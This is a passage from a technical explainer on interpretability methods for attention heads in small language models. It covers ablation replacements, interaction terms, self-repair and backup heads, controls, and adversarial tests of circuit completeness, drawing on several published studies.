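Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 when the text contains a name and 4 when it doesn't, and half of all texts contain a name. On a text with a name, the replacements differ as follows:

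| Replacement | New value | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information about the name, and the constant signal of at least 4 |
| Mean | 5 | The information about the name |
| Resampled | 4 or 6 | The information about the name, but only on average over many draws |

Replacing the output with zero takes it far outside its normal range. If later layers rely on a value of at least 4, the model may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with names. The mean, 5, is closer to normal, although this head never produces it. Resampling always gives a value that the head does produce, but half of the resampled values equal the original 6, so a single draw means little.

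Resampling also preserves any information that the original and replacement texts share, as with the country-promoting heads that Chughtai and colleagues tested. When a researcher resamples two heads at once, the result can depend on whether both replacements come from the same text. If both heads carry a name, replacements from one text might make the model strongly predict "Anna", while replacements from two texts might split its prediction between "Anna" and "Tom".

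Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of the problem with setting parts to zero. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", their model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. When they removed all but one of the layer 3 attention output subcomponents they had linked to this prediction, the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this subcomponent acts like a bias that sets the typical size of the activations, so the damage is poor evidence that it helps to close brackets.

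Subtracting $u_c v_c^\top$ from a weight matrix has exactly the same effect as setting the response $v_c \cdot x$ to zero at every token. It therefore still implies a replacement value, even though, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, working with weights avoids the need to choose one for activations. Zero is harmless for a subcomponent that is usually inactive, because that is its normal value. It is less natural for query subcomponent 316, which is causally important at nearly every token. If 316 had the same response everywhere, replacing that response with its mean would change nothing, while removing it could still eliminate a head's attention to recent tokens. Both results would be correct, since the heads would depend on the signal but not on any variation in it.

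### Changing where a head attends or what it moves

A head's output, $o_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h W_{OV}^h x_j$, combines an attention pattern with the content the head moves from each position. A researcher can replace either one while keeping the other.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on token X and 0.1 on token Y, and the content it would move along some feature is 2 from X and 0 from Y. Its contribution is 1.8. If we replace the pattern with even attention, the contribution falls to 1.0. If we keep the pattern but replace the content with 0 from X and 1 from Y, it falls to 0.1. If we replace both, the contribution is 0.5. The separate drops of 0.8 and 1.7 don't add up to the joint drop of 1.3, because the pattern multiplies the content.

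In layer 1 of the four-layer model, several heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but move largely different information. Removing a whole head removes both, so it can't show which one the model needed. Removing a query subcomponent changes the attention scores but not the values in the same layer, because the values are computed from the same input with a different matrix.

### Removing query subcomponent 316

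Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents in layer 1 and measured each head's average attention at each offset over a set of prompts. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference.

Removing 316 affects more than previous-token attention, because 316 interacts with all 48 key subcomponents in the layer, including 119, which responds to punctuation and other text boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also ran a narrower test on individual prompts, subtracting from the attention scores only the term that 316 and key subcomponent 329 contribute together. This destroyed attention to the recent past in all heads where it had been moderate or strong.

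These experiments establish that the attention patterns of several heads have a common cause. A single rank-one piece of the query matrix, which reads one direction of the residual stream, causes much of the heads' attention to recent tokens. Similar patterns alone would not have shown this, because each head's pattern could have had its own cause.

The comparison with other query subcomponents averages over all tokens, which can hide large local effects because most of these subcomponents are active at only a fraction of tokens. If a subcomponent is active at 1% of tokens and removing it lowers attention to the previous token by 0.5 there, the overall average falls by only 0.005. The comparison shows that subcomponent 316 matters most for recent-token attention on average, but others could still have strong effects where they are active.

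The experiments also don't show that the heads work together. Removing 316 would have the same effect even if it only merged the slices of heads that need the same constant signal for separate rules.

Their test of 316 measures attention, and a change in attention might not affect the prediction. They measured predictions in some other cases. For example, removing one output subcomponent in layer 3 changed the model's top prediction after "The princess lost" from "her" to "his". A similar test of 316 would have to measure how much each head's slice contributes to the result.

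### Removing one slice at a time

One can test a single head's slice by subtracting $u_c^h v_c^\top$ from that head's block of the query matrix and leaving the other five blocks unchanged. A fuller test of 316 would do this for each head in turn, then for all six together, and measure the effects on attention, the layer's output and the final prediction.

For attention within layer 1, removing 316 from every head already shows what removing each slice on its own would do. Heads in the same layer don't use each other's queries or outputs, so removing the slice in head 1 can't change where head 3 attends. Head 3's pattern therefore changes by the same amount whether we remove only its slice or every head's slice.

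The layer's output is the sum of what the heads write, so removing two slices changes it by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The heads can't depend on each other at this point either, but the measurement still shows what each slice contributes. If removing the slices in heads 1 and 3 shifts the output in the same direction, the slices supply similar information. If the shifts are opposite, the contributions partly cancel, and if they are perpendicular, the slices supply different information. This is more direct than comparing the subspaces the heads read and write, because it uses the vectors they actually write on a given text.

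One slice's effect can depend on another's only through later steps, because the next normalisation, the MLP layers and the later attention layers all process the total nonlinearly. Testing whether the heads depend on one another therefore requires measuring something after the layer, such as the final prediction.

A test for sharing could start with the bracket prompt, for which Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the model's subcomponents to those involved in predicting the closing bracket. In layer 1, 316 was the only query subcomponent left at the last position, and key subcomponents 329 and 119 remained at the opening bracket. When they removed the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at the last position, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. The prediction therefore depends on this layer's attention output, but the output subcomponents span several heads, so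 the result doesn't show which heads the model needs.

### The interaction term

Take two heads, A and B, that each have a slice of the same query subcomponent. Let $f$ be the final lead of the correct token's logit over that of its main rival. We measure $f$ with both slices in place, with only A's, with only B's and with neither, and calculate

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither}) .$$

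These invented results show three ways the heads might be related:

| Relation | Both | A only | B only | Neither | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Redundant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Jointly needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The formula becomes clearer if we regroup it:

$$I = \big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{B only})\big] - \big[f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{neither})\big] .$$

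The first bracket is what A's slice adds when B's is present, and the second is what it adds when B's is absent. In the additive case, A's slice adds 1 either way. In the redundant case, it adds nothing when B's is present and 4 when B's is absent. In the jointly needed case, it adds 4 when B's is present and nothing when B's is absent.

Removing each slice separately would give a misleading total in two of these cases. In the redundant case, the separate losses add up to 0, although the slices together account for all of the lead. In the jointly needed case, the losses add up to 8, twice the model's original lead.

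A parity task shows how two heads might come to depend on each other. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to compute output bits from 16 input bits. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. At one point in training, the loss dropped suddenly as two heads jointly learned where to attend for one output bit. With random inputs, two of the three bits give no information about the output. So if one head fetched two of the bits and the other fetched the third, the model would be right 100% of the time with both heads and 50% of the time with one or neither. The interaction would be 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +50 percentage points.

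### Reading the interaction correctly

An interaction of zero doesn't show that both heads contribute. If $f$ is 4 with both slices, 4 with only A's, 2 with only B's and 2 with neither, the interaction is zero because B's slice doesn't change $f$. Results therefore have to include each slice's separate effect as well as the interaction.

A positive interaction can also have more than one cause. In the example from the first section, later layers worked properly if the heads' total contribution was between 1 and 2.5. Let $f$ be 1 if they work and 0 if they don't. Two heads that contribute 0.6 each have an interaction of +1, because the total is in range only when both are present. A head that contributes 3.0 and another that corrects it by −1.0 also have an interaction of +1, for the same reason. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at the heads' contributions to the layer's output,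 which have the same sign in the first case and opposite signs in the second.

The interaction between two heads can change sign depending on a third. In the earlier example, three heads each contribute 0.6 towards a required total of 1. While head C is present, removing either A or B does no harm, but removing both does, so A and B look redundant and their interaction is −1. If C is absent, the model needs both A and B, and their interaction is +1. Six heads give 64 combinations of slices to keep or remove, which is manageable for a small model. A layer with 32 heads has more than four billion, so a researcher would have to choose groups to test or sample combinations at random.

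Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale of measurement. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two MLP subcomponents, separately and together, on the bracket prompt. These aren't attention heads, but the experiment provides the four measurements the formula needs. The table also gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the closing bracket's probability to the probability of everything else.

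| Subcomponents present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| Only the layer 2 subcomponent | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| Only the layer 3 subcomponent | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Neither | 0.046 | −3.03 |
| Interaction | +0.19 | −0.03 |

The two subcomponents seem to depend on each other when their effects are measured in probability, but in log-odds the effects are almost perfectly additive. Removing the layer 3 subcomponent lowers the log-odds by about 1.9 whether or not the other is present. The subcomponents seem dependent because probabilities can't fall below zero, so the first removal left less probability for the second to reduce. Log-odds are usually better for this purpose because contributions to the residual stream add to the logits almost directly. An interaction that appears only in the probabilities is weak evidence that two heads depend on each other.

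### Restoring one slice

Removing a slice tests whether the model needs it. To test whether a slice is enough by itself, you can remove all six and restore just that one. With two heads, this second test is redundant, because restoring A's slice repeats the "A only" measurement. With six heads, the two tests are quite different, because the first leaves five slices in place and the second leaves only one.

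If restoring the slice in head 1 brings back the whole prediction, and removing it from the intact model does no harm, then head 1 can produce the prediction but other heads can too. If removing the slice ruins the prediction and restoring it alone doesn't help, head 1 works only with at least one of the others. Restoration also keeps the head at its normal strength, whereas Kamath and colleagues scaled up a single head.

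Baherwani and colleagues used a test of this kind on whole heads in the Pythia language models, a family whose developers published copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. The researchers looked for the moment at which a model learned a particular skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. They then took the first checkpoint that had the skill and the one just before it, and proceeded as follows:

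1. They ran the later checkpoint on a prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing the pattern of one head with its later version and leaving its values as they were.
3. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 heads whose new patterns most increased the probability of the correct token.
4. They replaced the patterns of all 16 together.

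The new attention patterns closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and replacing more heads raised the probability further. No single head accounted for the improvement. For these skills, the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

That result shows that the patterns of several heads are jointly sufficient, but the heads may be doing different steps. In the number task, one head attends to the previous token and another uses this to find what to copy. Baherwani and colleagues consider both heads necessary, but the heads are composing two steps rather than sharing one. The selection could also miss heads that help only in combination. In the jointly needed case above, adding either slice to a model that has neither changes nothing, so a search that tests one head at a time would reject both.

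### Controls

Almost any large enough change to a model makes its predictions worse, so these tests need comparisons that show how much damage to expect from a change of similar size.

A fair control for removing query subcomponent 316 would keep its reading vector and replace each head's slice of its writing vector with a random one of the same length. Subtracting this matrix would change every query by the same amount as removing 316, but in a random direction. If attention to recent tokens fell just as much, the specific direction that 316 writes would not explain the drop. A random rank-one matrix with the same norm as 316 would be a less fair control, because its reading vector would also be random. In 768 dimensions, a random reading vector typically picks up only about 1/28 of an input's length, so subtracting the matrix might hardly change the queries at all.

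For whole heads, researchers can compare the effect of removing the chosen heads with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. In the storytelling study by Liu and colleagues, removing random heads also lowered the stories' ratings, so much of the drop from removing the chosen heads probably had little to do with which heads were removed.

A third kind of control uses inputs on which the removed part should not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar control when they edited one MLP subcomponent to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". They measured how much the edit changed predictions at all tokens where the subcomponent wasn't causally important, and separately at the 20 tokens on either side of those where it was. For query subcomponent 308, the control could use sentences without linking verbs. Subcomponent 316 is harder to control for because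 it matters almost everywhere. One would have to look for predictions that don't depend on recent tokens, rather than texts in which 316 is inactive.

### Removing two heads separately and together

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, combined several of these elements to study how Pythia models handle ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" but an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of such sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two representations of the ambiguous word. They then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings of how related the word's two uses were could be explained by these distances ($R^2$). The smallest model, Pythia-14M, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.15 by the end of training, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people.

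Two heads in layer 3 of this model attended strongly to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated". Their attention patterns looked alike on the original sentences, but the heads followed different rules. When Rivière and Trott changed a phrase to something like "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended mainly to "of", the token just before "lamb".

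To test whether the model needed these patterns, Rivière and Trott changed only the heads' query and key matrices, leaving the value and output matrices intact. In one version, they set both matrices to zero. If no bias terms remain, this makes all attention scores zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly. In another, they restored the matrices from the first step of training. They changed each head separately and both together, at many checkpoints, and did the same with two other heads in the layer as controls.

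| Replacement | Extra loss of $R^2$ compared with controls | Extra loss as a share of the intact model's $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.03 | 21 percentage points |
| Weights from the first step of training | 0.05 | 33 percentage points |

The model therefore relies more on these heads' attention patterns than on those of neighbouring heads. The two rows also show that the choice of replacement can considerably change the size of an effect for the same heads and task.

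These figures combine the separate and joint removals, so they don't give an interaction term. Rivière and Trott report that removing head 1 did more harm early in training, removing head 2 did more harm later, and removing both reduced performance more consistently. They suggest that one head may take over from another during training, which they call "passing the baton". If so, the joint removal would have a more consistent effect because it covers both periods, even if the heads never depended on each other at any one checkpoint. One could test this by calculating the interaction separately at each checkpoint, using the intact model, the two single removals and the joint removal.

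The results for the larger Pythia-410M were much weaker. Rivière and Trott chose six heads that attended to the deciding word across several kinds of sentence, and matched each with a control head from the same layer. Changing the chosen heads lowered $R^2$ by only about 0.001 more than changing the controls, averaged over the model's layers. This was roughly a thirtieth of the effect in the small model. In the last layer, where the intact model performed best, there was no measurable difference.

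Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of individual heads may overlap in the larger model, which has 384 heads compared with 24 in the smaller one. The small effects could also mean that the chosen heads attended to the right word without contributing much to the result. Removing groups of heads that attend in the same way could help distinguish these explanations. Removing enough redundant heads together should do far more damage than the sum of the single removals, while removing unimportant heads together should do little more damage than changing the same number of control heads.

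## Why removing one thing can mislead

The tiny effect of changing six heads in Pythia-410M could also have come from self-repair. In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate for a removed part during the same forward pass, so an important head can appear unimportant when it is removed.

The opposite mistake is to see a few parts of a model reproduce a prediction with everything else switched off and conclude that the rest played no role in it.

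### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case comes from the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), which the researchers called name movers, seemed to produce the answer. From the last word, they attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copied the name. To check the copying, the researchers passed names through each head's OV circuit and looked at which tokens the result would promote. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

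They then removed all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs there, but not which name. The lead fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated their search on the damaged model, they found that other heads now supplied the answer. They chose the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

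Removing several heads together is the usual way to deal with redundancy, but it works only if the removed set includes the heads that would take over. It failed here because the researchers removed the three heads they knew about and left the replacements in place.

### Replaced, or cancelled all along

A contribution can also vanish without consequences because it never counted. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates the two cases with a toy model. An earlier part writes $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and a later part adds $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. With $u = 2$, there are two ways for the output to stay the same when we set $x$ to zero:

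| | Rule for the later part | Intact output | Output with $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $f = -x$ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Removing the earlier part has no effect in either row, but only the second row contains two parts that can do the same job.

In real models, a later part usually erases only some of what an earlier part adds. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a part that adds $x$ to a logit and a later part that responds by adding $-0.7x$. Removing the first part also stops the response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. GPT-2 small may also contain examples of this. Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to names and lower their logits. Later work traced some of the apparent backup in this task to such heads lowering the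 logits less once the name movers were removed.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task is narrow, so Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without the help of any later part. If nothing compensated, removing the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. They define the difference as

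$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Heads were removed by replacing each one's output with its output on unrelated text.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, so removing them still did some harm. The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original effect, and the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost no guide to the loss from removing the head there. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the effect, such as 70%, was made up elsewhere.

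Some of the compensation doesn't come from any part doing the head's job. In Pythia models, no attention or MLP layer follows the last attention layer, yet its heads showed self-repair too. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If this number is $S'$ after the removal, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

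Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shortens the residual stream by enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it amplifies everything the other parts wrote.

The residual stream tends to get shorter because the outputs of different parts often point in similar directions. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of them with resampled outputs, 99% with mean outputs and 100% with zeros. Across many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

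MLP neurons account for some of the rest. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often do much of the repair, mostly by cancelling less than they did before the removal. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair.

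Removing an important head can reduce performance only slightly, for at least three reasons: another part takes over its function, a later part stops cancelling its output, or the normalisation rescales what is left. Of these, only the first is evidence that two heads can perform the same function.

### Why backup heads exist

Wang and colleagues suspected that other heads compensate for a removed one because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that can work without any one part. Rushing and Nanda lean towards what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads in different layers can do the same task, and the first one to do it adds a signal that the task is done.

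Two observations support the idea that name movers and backup heads respond to a common signal, which the name movers normally clear before the later backup heads can act on it. First, the backup heads also copy names in general text, so they do more than compensate for missing name movers. Second, the backup heads began copying names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

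If so, "backup" is a misleading name for heads that just come later. They share an ability with the name movers, but they contribute little to the result on this task when the model is intact.

Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against their hypothesis. They have the anecdotal impression that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired. If they're right, self-repair is less likely to hide the importance of those heads, which matters for the four-layer model because previous-token attention is the main candidate for sharing there. But the measurements cover only what heads add directly to the output, and a previous-token head in an early layer mostly provides input to later layers.

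### Telling backup from ordinary sharing

The most useful control is to freeze the suspected backup by holding its output at its value in the intact model. In this invented example, the right answer leads by 4, and head B is in a later layer than head A.

| Relation | B's contribution once A is gone | Lead lost without A, B frozen | Lead lost without A, B free | Lead lost without B | Lead lost without both |
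|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B is a backup for A | Rises from 0 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A is idle | Stays at 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing both heads gives the same result in every row, so joint removal alone can't identify the relationship. The clearest sign of backup is a gap between the frozen and free results, together with a rise in B's own contribution. If the heads are redundant copies, both write all the time, so B's output stays the same when you remove A, and the loss is small because later layers were already receiving more than necessary.

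Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so B can act as a backup only if it is in a later layer. In the four-layer model, layers 2 and 3 could compensate for removals in layer 1, so fully testing query subcomponent 316 would require repeating the removals with those layers frozen.

Freezing everything after a head, however, leaves only its direct effect, so a previous-token head whose output feeds an induction head would look useless. Wang and colleagues instead used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. Their direct routes may pass through MLP layers but not through other heads, so the direct effect they measured already includes compensation by MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda count that compensation as self-repair. This difference alone could lead two studies to report different amounts of repair for the same head.

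Choosing which heads to remove together is harder than removing them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which concerns how models recover from corrupted text, describes a test that makes four, six or all eight heads of a layer attend evenly to every position up to the current one. It uses three random sets per size. A random set of four contains a given pair of heads only 21% of the time, so three such sets miss the pair about half the time. Because the test treats each layer separately, it also can't remove a head together with its backup in a later layer. The name study removed the known heads and then searched again, which is a better way to find backups.

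### Six parts that predict "her"

In the earlier example, the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for all the subcomponents behind this prediction. They kept VPD's subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances for them, using as few subcomponents as possible while keeping "her" likely.

The simple search tested each candidate set of subcomponents with all the others switched off. The stricter search used VPD's random and adversarial masks, which vary the strengths of the other subcomponents. The table shows the probability of "her" for the set each search found. A subcomponent counts separately at each token position.

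| Set | All other parts off | Other parts at random strengths | Other parts set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, from the simple search | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, from the stricter search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two short paths. One is the path already described, from "princess" through layer 3 attention, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The adversary reduces the prediction to almost nothing without changing any of the six parts, even though this explanation looks better than before when tested with random masks.

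Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the parts that promote other words. In an invented example with two possible next words, the core parts add 3 to the logit of "her", a rival part adds 6 to the logit of "the", and a suppressor subtracts 4 from the logit of "the".

| Parts switched on | Logit of "her" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
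| All | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Core | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Core and rival | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Core and suppressor | 3 | −4 | 0.999 |

The core alone does better than the whole model because the rival is off, so there is nothing to suppress. The suppressor therefore looks unnecessary until the rival is turned back on. A set that withstands the adversary has to include the suppressor, and such a set gives nearly 100% when everything else is off. This may be why the 150-part set reaches 1.000.

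Bushnaq and colleagues regard scores far above the model's own as further evidence that the small sets are unfaithful. The 150-part set would also fail by that standard, so only the adversarial column distinguishes it from the small sets.

The small set is especially unsuitable for studying attention heads because it contains no query or key parts. With all of these switched off, as with the zeroed matrices in the previous section, every head spreads its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". A third of the attention still reaches "princess", which is apparently enough to predict "her". Because the six parts make this prediction without the routing that the real model uses, we can't use them to learn whether any heads share that routing.

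The small set looks even more arbitrary when compared with the one for a second prompt. After "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. The stricter search found 160 parts, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the set for "princess". The simple search again found six parts, but none of them are among the six for "princess". Both small sets include a piece of the path that starts from "lost", but one keeps the path's layer 2 parts and the other keeps its layer 0 parts. A sufficient set is one of several possible selections, so a part's absence from it is weak evidence that the part does nothing.

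The adversary explains only part of the difference between 6 and 150, because the simple search also penalised importance about 11 times as heavily, which favours smaller sets. The larger set is incomplete, since its 0.443 is below the model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained it against searches of only four steps, and longer searches did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole.

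### Brackets and the missing layer

The bracket prompt from the previous section allows a fairer comparison because the two searches' penalties differed only by a factor of two. On this prompt, the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The stricter search kept 158 parts, and the simple search kept 14. The main path through those 14 runs from the opening bracket through layer 0 and layer 2 to the output, skipping layer 1 attention. The 14 parts still predict the bracket when everything else is turned off, but they fail completely against the adversary.

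In the full model, as the previous section described, removing the layer 1 attention outputs at the last position nearly eliminates the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues made the same removal in the 158-part set, and the result depended on what the other parts were doing:

| Setting | Probability after the removal |
|---|---|
| 158-part set, all other parts off | About 1.000 |
| 158-part set, other parts set by the adversary | 0.021 |
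| Full model | 0.015 |

When only the 158 parts are on, layer 1 attention appears to be irrelevant, probably because most of these parts are specialised for closing brackets and similar symbols. Hardly anything remains that could predict another token, so the model still predicts the closing bracket without the information from layer 1. The adversarial result is close to that of the full model, which is good evidence that the adversary isn't only producing artificial failures.

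The full-model result also needs care, because the removal disrupted much more than the bracket prediction. The model's top prediction afterwards was an end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056. Removing the layer 2 attention outputs lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket to a similar value, 0.02, but raised that of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but could no longer identify the right type. This is more specific evidence about what layer 2 contributes than the full-model result is about layer 1.

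Layer 2 also seems to depend on layer 1 here. Layer 1's output helps trigger a query in layer 2 for an opening bracket, so some of the damage from removing layer 1 comes from disrupting that query.

### Can a test be too severe?

The main objection to adversarial tests, which Bushnaq and colleagues raise about their own decomposition, is that an adversary can exploit noise in parts the model is hardly using. The objection is stronger for a set found for one prompt, because the adversary has only one prediction to ruin and can adapt to the noise on that prompt. For the whole decomposition, it had to use the same settings on many texts. One could check by applying the settings that destroy the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" to similar sentences. If they do the same damage there, they probably reveal a systematic gap.

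On "The lady lost", the six parts again give "her" a probability of 0.895 with the other parts off, but only 0.275 with them at random strengths. Random strengths aren't tuned to any noise, so this result suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. The six-part account is fragile even when the strengths aren't chosen to break it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also reply that the noisy parts do contribute slightly to the output. Leaving them out makes the description slightly less faithful but much shorter, a trade-off they usually consider worthwhile. On this view, a description that fails an adversarial test can still be useful, but the failure rules out the claim that nothing outside the description matters.

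The other objection, which applies to every ablation, is that removing a part can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda, who raise this objection, recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation and changing single paths instead of whole components. The objection also applies to adversarial masks. Training never produced the masked weights, so the resulting activations may be abnormal even though, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, every combination of their parts is a valid set of weights for the original architecture. A better defence of these masks is that people who edit models will create such states and need to know what happens in them.

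The name study offers rare evidence on how useful the most severe tests are. Wang and colleagues tested whether their proposed circuit of 26 heads was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. They then compared the two leads, meaning how far the correct name's logit exceeded the wrong name's in each. The leads differed little when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they used a greedy search to find the worst set, adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

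They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the scores of names. With nothing removed, it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. But the milder tests, random and group removals, showed that it was less complete and therefore the worse explanation. The greedy search, the harshest test, couldn't distinguish the two circuits because both had similarly large failures.

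### How strict a test of sharing should be

How strict the test must be depends on the claim. To show that two heads both contribute to a prediction, it is enough to remove them separately and together, use realistic replacements, and repeat the removals with suspected backup heads frozen. To show that only these heads produce the prediction, a researcher must also vary the other heads, and switching them all off isn't enough. An adversarial search over the other heads' settings is then appropriate, provided it has to find settings that do damage across many prompts. The researcher should also report how long the search ran and how a rival explanation fared against it.

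Researchers disagree about how often the simpler tests are good enough. Rushing and Nanda think incomplete self-repair is tolerable when the aim is to find a circuit, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and even a large underestimate of a head's importance rarely changes which heads are included. Bushnaq and colleagues believe sets of components found without adversarial testing are likely to leave out parts the model needs, and that this affects a large share of the published work on circuits.

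These positions are partly compatible, because finding the most important heads is easier than showing that the others are dispensable. They conflict over how to treat parts with small effects. Rushing and Nanda concede that self-repair can lead researchers to misclassify borderline parts, and a claim of sharing often depends on these parts, such as a modest share of a subcomponent in a second or third head. Nobody has established how much adversarial robustness is enough to settle those cases.
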